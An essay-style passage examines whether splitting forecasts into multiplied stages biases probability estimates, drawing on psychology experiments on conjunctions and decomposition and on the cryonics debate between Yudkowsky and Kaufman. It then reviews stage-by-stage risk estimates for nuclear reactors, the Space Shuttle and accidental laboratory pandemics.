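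In the earlier example of an actor of unknown skill, each stage passed should multiply the odds that the actor is capable by 4.5. A forecaster as conservative as these participants would multiply them by about 1.7, and would put the chance of passing all five stages at 2.9% instead of the correct 11.8%. The participants had real balls to look at, and there is no obvious reason why someone who has to imagine the evidence would do better.

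### The direction of the error

Suppose a forecaster moves every probability a quarter of the way toward 50%, so that 90% becomes 80% and 10% becomes 20%. If six stages should each get 90%, their product should be 53%, but the forecaster gets 26%. If six stages should each get 10%, their product should be one in a million, but the forecaster gets a number 64 times too high. Moving probabilities toward 50% therefore lowers the product when the stages are more likely than not, and raises it when they are unlikely.

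The two errors differ in size because each changes the product by the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. Estimating a 90% stage at 80% lowers the product by a ninth, whereas estimating a 10% stage at 20% doubles it. A single 10% stage therefore more than cancels the effect of five 90% stages. For the list with one stage at 1% and five at 95%, the true product is 0.77%, but the same forecaster would get 5.5%, about seven times too much.

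Giving each stage a middling probability can make the final estimate too high as well as too low, which weakens the psychological half of the objection. If a sceptic's case rests on one very hard stage, this error is more likely to have raised their estimate of the outcome than lowered it. A critic who sees a column of 50s and 60s can suspect that the forecaster has avoided extreme numbers, but can't tell from that whether the honest numbers would be 90% or 10%. To argue that the product is too low, the critic needs separate grounds for thinking that the stages are likely, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

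### When people judge the whole at once

The evidence on the other side comes from people who weren't multiplying probabilities. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked subjects to choose between gambles, some on a single event and others on a series of events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance of a whole series happening and underestimated the chance of at least one event in a series happening. In both cases their judgement stayed too close to the probability of the single events.

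The chance of drawing a red ball seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing it each time, is 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss. Someone who starts from 90% and adjusts too little will prefer to bet on the seven draws. Psychologists call this habit of adjusting too little from a starting number anchoring. If the bag is only 10% red, the chance of at least one red ball in seven draws is 52%, but someone who starts from 10% will think it much lower. People who anchor in this way will overestimate the chance that a plan with many parts will work, and underestimate a danger that could arise in many ways.

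Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, investigated why people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. She varied whether the events were repeated or unique, whether one caused another, and whether people answered in percentages or in chances. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations, so anchoring is probably only part of the explanation.

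People also commit the conjunction fallacy, from which Yudkowsky took his original name for the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Subjects ranked eight statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although the first can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

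Tversky and Kahneman tested undergraduates with no training in statistics, graduate students who had taken at least one statistics course, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses. They used two problems and two ways of asking with each group. In all twelve comparisons, the combined description ranked higher than its less likely part.

They got a similar result without using a story. They asked 52 students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Another 53 students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but the "ing" words are much easier to think of.

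Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that people commit the conjunction fallacy 80% of the time or more for some pairs of events, and very rarely for others. A vivid account of how a catastrophe might unfold is likely to lead people into it, because each added detail can make the account feel more plausible while making it less probable.

### Two methods, two errors

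Both sets of findings can be true of the same person, because a stage-by-stage estimate and a judgement of the whole use intuition at different points. Wyer (1976) gave people statements about how common two attributes were, and asked for the probability that someone had each attribute and the probability that someone had both. The answers for both attributes together rose and fell closely with the products of the separate answers, but were consistently higher. If Wyer's subjects had been forecasting a two-stage event, multiplying their own numbers would have given a lower figure than their direct estimate of the whole.

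The pull toward the middle is enough to produce such a gap without any anchoring. The forecaster who moves every probability a quarter of the way to 50% can either do this to each of six stages and multiply, or do it once to the true chance of the whole:

| True chance of each stage, given the earlier ones | True chance of all six | Chance of each stage as judged | Product of the six judged stages | Chance of the whole as judged directly |
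| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 53% | 80% | 26% | 52% |
| 70% | 12% | 65% | 7.5% | 21% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 50% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 35% | 0.18% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 20% | 0.0064% | 12.5% |

In the top row, the direct estimate is almost right and the product is half what it should be. From the 50% row down, the product is either right or slightly too high in absolute terms, while the direct estimate is far too high. The direct estimates in the last two rows are probably unrealistically high, because few people would give 12.5% to something they could see was close to impossible. Anchoring would raise the direct estimate further in every row except the last, by pulling it toward the probability of a single stage.

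When the product of a forecaster's stage probabilities is much lower than their gut estimate of the outcome, these experiments don't settle which figure to trust. Yudkowsky would distrust the product, while the 1970s psychologists would have distrusted the gut estimate. Which figure is more accurate depends on how likely the stages really are, and the best evidence about which method works better in practice comes from studies that score forecasts against what happened.

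### What a list brings to mind and what it hides

Lists also change which possibilities people think about. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Their experiments confirmed their main prediction, that naming the parts of an event makes it seem more likely. People rate death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" as more likely than death from "natural causes", though the two phrases cover the same deaths.

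The effect appears even when people can't take the mention of a possibility, such as cancer, as a hint that it is common. Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Although the digits were random, the estimates for them still added up to more than 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found cases in which the probabilities of the parts added up to less than the probability of the whole, as well as cases in which they added up to more.

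Tversky and Koehler also found that an event seems less likely when the alternatives to it are listed separately. If that carries over to forecasts, a list of stages should make an outcome seem less likely before anyone multiplies, because it gives six ways the outcome could fail to happen and describes the outcome itself in a single phrase. A list of routes to catastrophe should have the opposite effect. Sceptics tend to list stages and people who are worried tend to list routes, so each side's list would make its own conclusion seem more plausible.

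The most direct evidence on missing routes comes from *Fault Trees*, in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram of the things that can go wrong with a system. The full tree had branches such as a weak battery, a defective fuel system and vandalism, with a last branch for "all other problems". People imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

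Others saw a tree with several main branches removed. They should have attributed the problems on those branches to "all other problems", but they were largely insensitive to what was missing. People also thought a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one, though adding detail to the whole tree made little difference.

The study supports Yudkowsky on alternative routes better than his own example did, because traders had already seen and priced Trump's contested-convention route. It also suggests that adding a line for "some other way" to a list of stages is a weak remedy. The people who looked at the shortened tree had such a line and still gave it too little probability.

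## Do forecasts improve when a question is split into parts?

Yudkowsky's advice to drop stage-by-stage estimates depends on the claim that people who split a question get worse answers than people who answer it directly. Researchers have studied this since the 1970s as judgemental decomposition, which means breaking a problem into parts, estimating each part and recombining the results. Most of their experiments split a quantity, such as the number of car accidents in a year. Far fewer have tested splitting a probability, as a stage-by-stage estimate does.

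### Splitting a quantity

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected splitting to help mainly with numbers that are both very large and unfamiliar. They recruited 280 people through newspaper advertisements at the University of Oregon and randomly assigned them either to estimate quantities directly or to estimate the parts of a formula for each quantity. They scored each answer by its error ratio, which is 1 for a perfect answer and 2 for an answer that is half or double the truth.

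| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Correct answer | Typical error ratio, direct | Typical error ratio, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
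| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, but only the gains for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant. It increased the error for three of the four small quantities, and the estimates of Argentine immigration became almost ten times worse. MacGregor and Armstrong describe a roughly 20-fold improvement for the large quantities, but their figure is the median difference between the error ratios. The median ratio fell from about 27 to about 8.5, roughly a threefold improvement.

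The figures for car accidents, the most impressive in the table, are inconsistent. The paper also reports that a quarter of the split estimates were below about 1.2 million, a twentieth of the truth, and that another quarter were above 63 million, so the typical ratio must be at least 2.7. That would still be a large improvement on 93, so the inconsistency doesn't change the overall result.

A more serious problem is that some of the gain may have come from extra thought. People in the split group answered only half as many questions because of time constraints, which suggests that they spent longer on each one.

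The pattern agrees with earlier work. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two studies, from 1975 and 1988, and found that splitting improved the estimates of all nine large, unfamiliar quantities but made no overall difference for the other six. They also report that Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found splitting more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, including a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii.

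In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), a review of the research, MacGregor advises forecasters to split a question only when they can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) report in *Forecasting Principles* that the review covered 15 tests from three studies and found that splitting reduced error by 42% under high uncertainty. The 1975, 1988 and 1994 studies together contain 15 tests with large, unfamiliar quantities. If those are the same 15, the 42% summarises the results above and adds no new evidence. The evidence would also come from overlapping research teams, since Armstrong worked on the 1975 and 1994 studies and MacGregor on the 1988 and 1994 ones.

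Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) got a less encouraging result in *Divide and conquer*. They asked people for a range of possible values for each almanac quantity, from very low to very high, instead of a single best guess. Some people judged the quantity directly, some used a formula that the experimenters supplied, and some devised their own. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the middle estimates or on how well the ranges matched the truth. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that Henrion's subjects found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so finding the parts easier does not guarantee a better answer.

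Splitting did change the direction of the error. Henrion's subjects tended to guess too low when they estimated directly and too high when they split the question. The Oregon data look similar. At least three-quarters of the direct estimates were too low on the questions about area, accidents and trousers, while at least three-quarters of the split estimates were too high on those about shoes, wheat and Argentine immigrants.

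The formula for Argentine immigrants included the population of the United States, which the median person got wrong by a factor of only about two, so most of the 47-fold error must have come from the other parts. If those parts included small shares of the population, people may have overstated them, as they overstate small probabilities in experiments, and the product would then be far too high. MacGregor and Armstrong didn't test this explanation.

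### From quantities to probabilities

The quantity experiments offer at most indirect support for stage-by-stage estimates of catastrophe. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too high when asked directly for very small numbers, such as a person's chance of dying from botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. By their reasoning, splitting should help with a tiny, unfamiliar probability, but all the extreme values in their experiment were large.

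The parts also differ in whether a forecaster can look them up. Someone estimating shoe production can look up the population, and MacGregor and Armstrong note that a practical forecaster would. But if no similar project has ever existed, there is no record of how often such projects succeed at a fifth stage after succeeding at four others.

The most direct test of splitting a probability into parts is *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988). Thirty-six people without training in forecasting gave probabilities for real future events, including compound events made up of simpler ones. They also gave probabilities for the simpler events and conditional probabilities linking them, which the researchers used to calculate a second forecast for each compound event. The calculated forecasts were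 no better calibrated than the direct ones, where good calibration means that, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They were also no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

Wright and colleagues expected people to find compound events harder to judge than simple ones, but found very little difference. They concluded that untrained people may judge a complex event just as well directly as by splitting it into parts. The study undermines the claim that splitting improves forecasts, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's view that splitting makes them much worse. It had only 36 participants, too few to settle the question for forecasts of a few percent, where his objection matters most.

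*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) found a clear benefit from a different kind of splitting. Business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event, and the answers that used a related event were more accurate and more consistent when the students repeated the test. The standard formula for combining the parts is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

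Suppose a firm has a 40% chance of winning a contract, a 70% chance of making a profit if it wins and a 20% chance if it loses. Its chance of making a profit is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. A forecaster who treated the contract as a necessary stage would calculate only 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, and miss the 12% chance that the firm loses the contract but still makes a profit. Using the full formula requires the forecaster to consider that possibility.

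The formula gives a weighted average, so the answer always lies between 20% and 70%, whatever errors the forecaster makes about the contract, while a product of probabilities can fall toward zero as stages are added. The researchers attributed the benefit to less random error and fewer overly extreme probabilities, but multiplying many stages tends to produce extreme probabilities. The success of this method is therefore weak evidence about whether stage-by-stage estimates are accurate.

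*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for the random error in a split estimate, based on the properties of its parts. The paper deals with consistency rather than accuracy. A forecaster who always writes 50% for every stage is perfectly consistent but may be inaccurate.

Errors are more likely to cancel when they are unrelated, and MacGregor warns in a review that multiplication is especially sensitive to related errors. Suppose the correct probability for each of six stages is 50%, and a forecaster is off by a factor of 1.3 on each, writing either 65% or 38%. If each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the product is within a factor of 1.7 of the truth 78% of the time. If all six errors go the same way, it is off by a factor of 4.8. A forecaster who is generally too sceptical about a subject will make errors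 that go the same way.

### Conditional trees and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way of splitting questions called a conditional tree. Forecasters start from a distant outcome and look for nearer events that would change their probability of it. For each event, they estimate the probability of the outcome twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't. This has the same structure as the example of the firm and its contract, so it allows for other routes to the outcome. But conditional trees are meant to find informative questions, and a question can be informative even when the final probability is wrong.

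Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, are another possible source of evidence, because the advice drawn from research on them includes splitting hard questions into parts. Readers discussing *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post that reviews this literature, could not find a randomised trial of that advice. Superforecasters may be accurate because they work harder, know more or update their forecasts more often, and one reader argued that any benefit from splitting could come from the extra thinking it requires.

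The post quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found that only a few studies had compared split forecasts with those of a control group. The clearest successes involved time series, such as a firm's monthly sales. In one study, people made better forecasts when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, report that splitting reduced error by 35% on average, but their own paper is also about time series. The post points out that these methods have little in common with multiplying the probabilities of events.

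### Cryonics and sales funnels

In the 2016 exchange, Yudkowsky offered Kaufman's cryonics estimate as the most egregious example of the fallacy. The estimate can't yet be shown to be inaccurate, because nobody will know for decades whether people frozen today can be revived. The dispute was about whether Kaufman had made the errors Yudkowsky described.

Kaufman replied that each of his figures was the chance of one failure, given that no earlier failure on the list had occurred. For example, he estimated the chance of his cryonics organisation going out of business on the assumption that society had not collapsed. He had explained this in a footnote and wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed it. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. That answers the charge of bias well, but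 someone with no motive to reach a low number can still revise too little when imagining a surprise.

Kaufman's evidence for the method in general was the sales funnel. He wrote that funnel estimates "do pretty well" and are much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gave no data. His claim is plausible, but businesses get their rates by counting, so those rates already reflect any factor common to the stages. In the earlier example of actors of unknown skill, someone who watched 1,000 of them would see about 340 pass the first stage and about 194 of those pass the second. The observer could calculate the second rate, 57%, from these counts without considering skill.

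Sales funnels therefore don't show whether people can produce good inputs without data, and neither does sports betting. A reader of the post on decomposition argued that the sensible way to forecast the World Cup is to combine a team's chances in each match, with an adjustment for recent results. But forecasters can estimate the size of that adjustment from many past football matches.

Kaufman also argued that going through the stages helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own projects to go more smoothly than they do. This is useful because people often overestimate the chance that many things will all go right. He ended by asking readers for more examples of the method succeeding or failing.

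### What would settle the question

Silver's forecast about Trump cannot show that there is a systematic bias, even if it was a bad forecast. If forecasters correctly gave 100 independent events a 2% chance each, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one of them happened, and people would remember the forecast for an event that happened. Arbital itself accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, and criticises him more for the chances he gave to the last two stages. Even aront, who believes the bias exists, had found no good evidence of it.

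The post on decomposition proposes an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts, each randomly assigned to splitting or a control method, and spend 20 minutes on each. They could finish in less than six hours. Fixing the time would prevent extra effort from favouring either method, but 70 forecasts are too few to detect the suspected bias. If split forecasts average 5% and the events really happen 10% of the time, researchers need about 185 split forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They need nearly 1,000 to distinguish 1% from 2%. The forecasts would have to be about separate events, because a hundred forecasts about the same election would mostly be right or wrong together.

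Researchers could test Yudkowsky's psychological claim with fewer questions. They would ask forecasters for the probability of a later stage assuming the earlier stages happen, then ask again if those stages do happen. If people revise too little when they imagine surprises, the second answer should be higher on average whenever success at the early stages suggests the later one is more likely. Comparing both answers with the outcomes would show which was more accurate. Unrelated news would also change some answers, but over many questions it should raise them about as often as it lowers them.

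AI systems that make forecasts could make large samples easier to collect. A language model can answer the same question whole and in parts in separate sessions, with no memory of its first answer, which a person can't do. The events would have to happen after the model's training data ends, because the data might otherwise include the results. Such a test would show how splitting affects that model's forecasts, but human forecasters might make different mistakes.

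## How did step-by-step estimates fare for reactors, the Space Shuttle and laboratory pandemics?

Most experiments on splitting a question into steps use almanac facts or events that resolve within months. Engineers and public-health researchers have applied the method to disasters so rare that nobody could check the estimates when they were published. Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle have since run long enough to allow a rough check. There is still no such record for accidental pandemics from laboratories, but two sides argued over that estimate in print, factor by factor.

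### Meltdowns

When the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission ordered a study of reactor accidents in 1972, it had little operating history to draw on. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melting. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at any higher rate at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time. For 200 reactor-years the limit is 1.5% per reactor per year, so the record could not rule out one or two meltdowns a year in a country with 100 reactors.

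Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took about 60 people three years and some $4 million. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its document number.

The team drew event trees, which start with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. Each path through the tree is a stage-by-stage estimate. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The failure probabilities came from fault trees that went down to individual pumps, valves and human errors. The team also used conditional probabilities where one failure obviously depended on another. For example, emergency pumps need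 electricity, so they had no chance of working on paths where the power had failed.

The paths added up to about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and the team estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. The executive summary used such numbers to make reassuring comparisons, and put the chance of someone living near a reactor dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year.

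The alternative at the time was a direct estimate, which had no better foundation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 on the probability of a very severe accident and arrived at around one in a million per reactor-year. The Commission also admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

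In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that the error bands were too narrow. Some of the study's choices pushed the figure up. The team had given operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and had used cautious regulatory values for many uncertain inputs. Other choices pushed it down. For example, the team had not adequately accounted for equipment failing together. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and human error added as little risk as the team had claimed.

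They also wrote that no event tree can list every path to an accident, so analysts have to show with reasonable assurance that the missing paths add little risk. They still judged the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to prove the risk of a melt was far below the upper limit implied by operating experience. In January 1979 the Commission disowned the executive summary. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission's statement that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

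### Two pumps that fail together

Reactors have spare copies of important equipment so that one can fail harmlessly. The spares help much less when common-cause failure is possible, as with the two safety valves in the earlier example.

For some such cases, Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of two limits. The lower limit was the product of the separate failure probabilities, and the upper limit was the failure probability of one component alone. For the two valves, with limits of one in a million and one in a thousand, the geometric mean is about one in 32,000. Nobody disputes the upper limit, which is the Fréchet bound. But nothing about how pumps or valves work implies that the true probability lies halfway between the limits on a logarithmic scale.

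The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s, replaces that convention with a quantity that engineers can estimate from maintenance records. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables its copies as well. If each of two pumps fails to start with probability Q, then approximately

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

Suppose each pump fails 1% of the time and β is 10%. Shared causes disable both pumps 0.1% of the time, and separate faults coincide another 0.008% of the time, so both fail 0.108% of the time. Multiplying 1% by 1% gives 0.01%, about one-eleventh of that. Once one pump has failed, the chance that the other fails is nearly 11%, not 1%. A third pump would cut the risk a hundredfold if failures were independent, but in this model it cuts the risk only from 0.108% to 0.1%, because the shared cause disables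 all three.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy. Its advantage over imagining a surprise is that people can count how many past failures had a shared cause.

### The record since 1975

In March 1979, two months after the Commission's statement, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had warned about this type of accident, concluding that small leaks, operating disturbances and human errors contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis's group complained in 1978 that the Commission had not changed its priorities to match. The trees were therefore a useful guide to what might go wrong, even though their total was doubtful.

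One melt is weak evidence about the total risk. American reactors had run for only about 200 further reactor-years when the accident happened, and at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year the chance of a melt in that time was 1%. But stopping the count just after an accident exaggerates the rate. American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with no second melt, and at 1 in 20,000 the chance of at least one melt in that time is 22%. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000.

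The world's power reactors have together run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three units at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The American estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would imply about one. However, Chernobyl was a type of reactor that Rasmussen's team did not study, and the three Fukushima melts had one cause, a tsunami that flooded the emergency power supplies. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there have been three, and the chance of three or more would be about 8% if the estimate was right. The estimate was therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of a few. Fukushima also involved the kind of shared failure that Lewis's group thought the study had handled badly.

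Defenders of the nuclear industry thought WASH-1400 had overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the estimate was most likely twelve times too high, and at most four times too low. The record fits the second claim much better than the first. The comparison also accepted that WASH-1400's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. In later assessments, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the frequency of core damage with a probability distribution instead of a single number.

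### The Space Shuttle

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. In his appendix to the commission's report, he pointed out that management's figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of two or more losses in that many missions was about one in a million by management's estimate and 39% by the engineers'.

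Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 for Shuttle failure had little to do with multiplying stages. One NASA document that Feynman quoted argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". In a memoir published in 1988, he described another paper that gave a tiny probability of failure to almost every part, including 1 in 10 million for a burst pipe. He concluded that somebody had chosen the figures so that they would add up to 1 in 100,000. They were added because the failure of any one part could destroy the vehicle, and nobody had measured them. The record of earlier rockets gave a much better estimate. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets.

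Challenger's boosters do illustrate, on a small scale, the error of treating linked failures as independent. Each joint had two rubber seals, the second a backup for the first. Cold stiffened both, and the pressure of ignition opened the joint that both were supposed to close. Multiplying separate failure probabilities for the two seals would have badly understated the danger. But NASA had accepted by the end of 1982 that the second seal was not a dependable backup, and it kept flying the Shuttle, a failure of judgement that better arithmetic would not have prevented.

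NASA had also had a bad experience with multiplying many probabilities together. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in IEEE Spectrum in 1989 that a numerical risk assessment by General Electric for Apollo had put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. NASA set the method aside. Six of the seven attempted landings then succeeded. If each had had a 5% chance, the probability of that result would have been about one in ten million. A lunar mission requires many things to all work, so this looks like the error Yudkowsky described, although pessimistic failure rates for individual components could also have produced the low estimate.

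### An infection every million years

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain experiments that might make respiratory viruses more dangerous or transmissible. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and estimated the chance that such research would accidentally start a pandemic. Their estimate had two stages, in which a worker becomes infected and the infection then spreads out of control.

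The estimate for the infection stage used reports from American laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens. From 2004 to 2010, workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment, had four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. For the spread stage, published simulations and simple models gave a probability between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two stages gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

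Their other source was the record of a government institute's own laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every hundred full-time workers. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have a 0.5% to 6% chance of starting a pandemic each year, about fifty times the estimate from the first source. So even the input that came from counting infections was uncertain by a large factor. The two authors listed reasons the result might be too high, such as better containment and vaccinated staff, and reasons it might be too low, such as laxer standards in other countries.

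Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who ran experiments of this kind, answered in January 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, kept the two stages but multiplied in six further factors for the safety measures at his laboratory and the properties of its viruses:

| Step | Multiply by | Result, per worker-year | Where the number came from |
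| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker infected | | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | No virus infections reported in 70,000 worker-years |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Vaccine studies in healthy adults |
| Prompt drug treatment | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Drug studies |
| Infection spreads | 0.05 to 0.6 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Lipsitch and Inglesby's range |
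| Treated worker passes on less virus | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Assumption, with reference to earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ to 6 × 10⁻¹² | Assumption: one contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus spreads less well between people | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹² | Assumption |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so by the fourth row Fouchier expected an infection less than once in a million years. By the last row, he expected an infection to spread less than once in 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range was one accidental pandemic in about 830 laboratory-years, roughly forty million times Fouchier's final figure.

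### The rejoinder

The journal printed *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* alongside his letter. In it, Lipsitch and Inglesby went through the chain factor by factor.

They first addressed the starting rate. Fouchier had treated zero infections in 70,000 worker-years as proof of a rate below 1 in 70,000, but by the rule of three the rate could be three times higher. For the 2,044 laboratory-years, the same rule gives an upper limit of 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from. The absence of virus infections is therefore poor evidence that virus laboratories are safer. The limit should be higher still, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include other containment levels and laboratories that study only bacteria. The number of laboratory-years for level 3 alone was not public.

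Fouchier had also pointed out that ten years of these experiments had produced no recorded infection. He later said that just over a handful of laboratories do this work. If that means seven, they accumulated 70 laboratory-years, and zero infections is compatible with a rate as high as 4% per laboratory per year.

The objection about vaccines and drugs is that many of the workers behind the 0.2% infection rate were already vaccinated or received prompt treatment after a suspected exposure. Their infection rate already reflects that protection, so multiplying it by 0.35 and 0.2 counts the protection twice. If all the workers had been protected, removing the double count would make the answer about 14 times as high.

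Several of the factors also depend on somebody noticing the exposure. A worker who doesn't know about an exposure doesn't take the drug or go into quarantine. Fouchier multiplied 0.2 for the drug by 0.01 for quarantine and got 0.002. But if 10% of exposures go unnoticed, the combined factor is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1, about 0.102, or 51 times as high. Even if only 1% go unnoticed, it is six times as high. The combined factor can't be lower than the share of exposures that go unnoticed, however good the drug and the quarantine are. Fouchier thought his monitoring made unnoticed exposures unlikely but gave no number. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review of past laboratory infections in which most cases had no identifiable direct cause, and in many of them nobody may have noticed a failure.

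They also identified another route, in which staff send dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory believing it to be harmless. This happened in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014. Once the material leaves, the original laboratory's training and equipment protect nobody. Fouchier later replied, fairly, that none of these incidents had caused an infection, and they do not show that the route is common. But even if it started a pandemic only once in a million laboratory-years, that would be about 33,000 times more likely than Fouchier estimated for his whole chain of events.

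Lipsitch and Inglesby called Fouchier's factor of 10 for better facilities arbitrary, and said much the same of his factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought treatment would make a worker less infectious by a factor of 5 to 8, not Fouchier's 100, provided the infection was caught early and the drug and vaccine worked. Removing all three factors, which multiply to 100,000, cuts Fouchier's interval from 33 billion years to about 330,000, before any correction for dependence or for accidents elsewhere. Lipsitch and Inglesby also checked whether an intermediate result was plausible. The second row of Fouchier's calculation gave one infection per 700,000 worker-years, a rate far below existing estimates for any category of laboratory.

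Fouchier conceded some of this in April 2015 in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, his response to a different critic, Lynn Klotz. He agreed that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses in question, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus, but he did not revise his estimate of 33 billion years.

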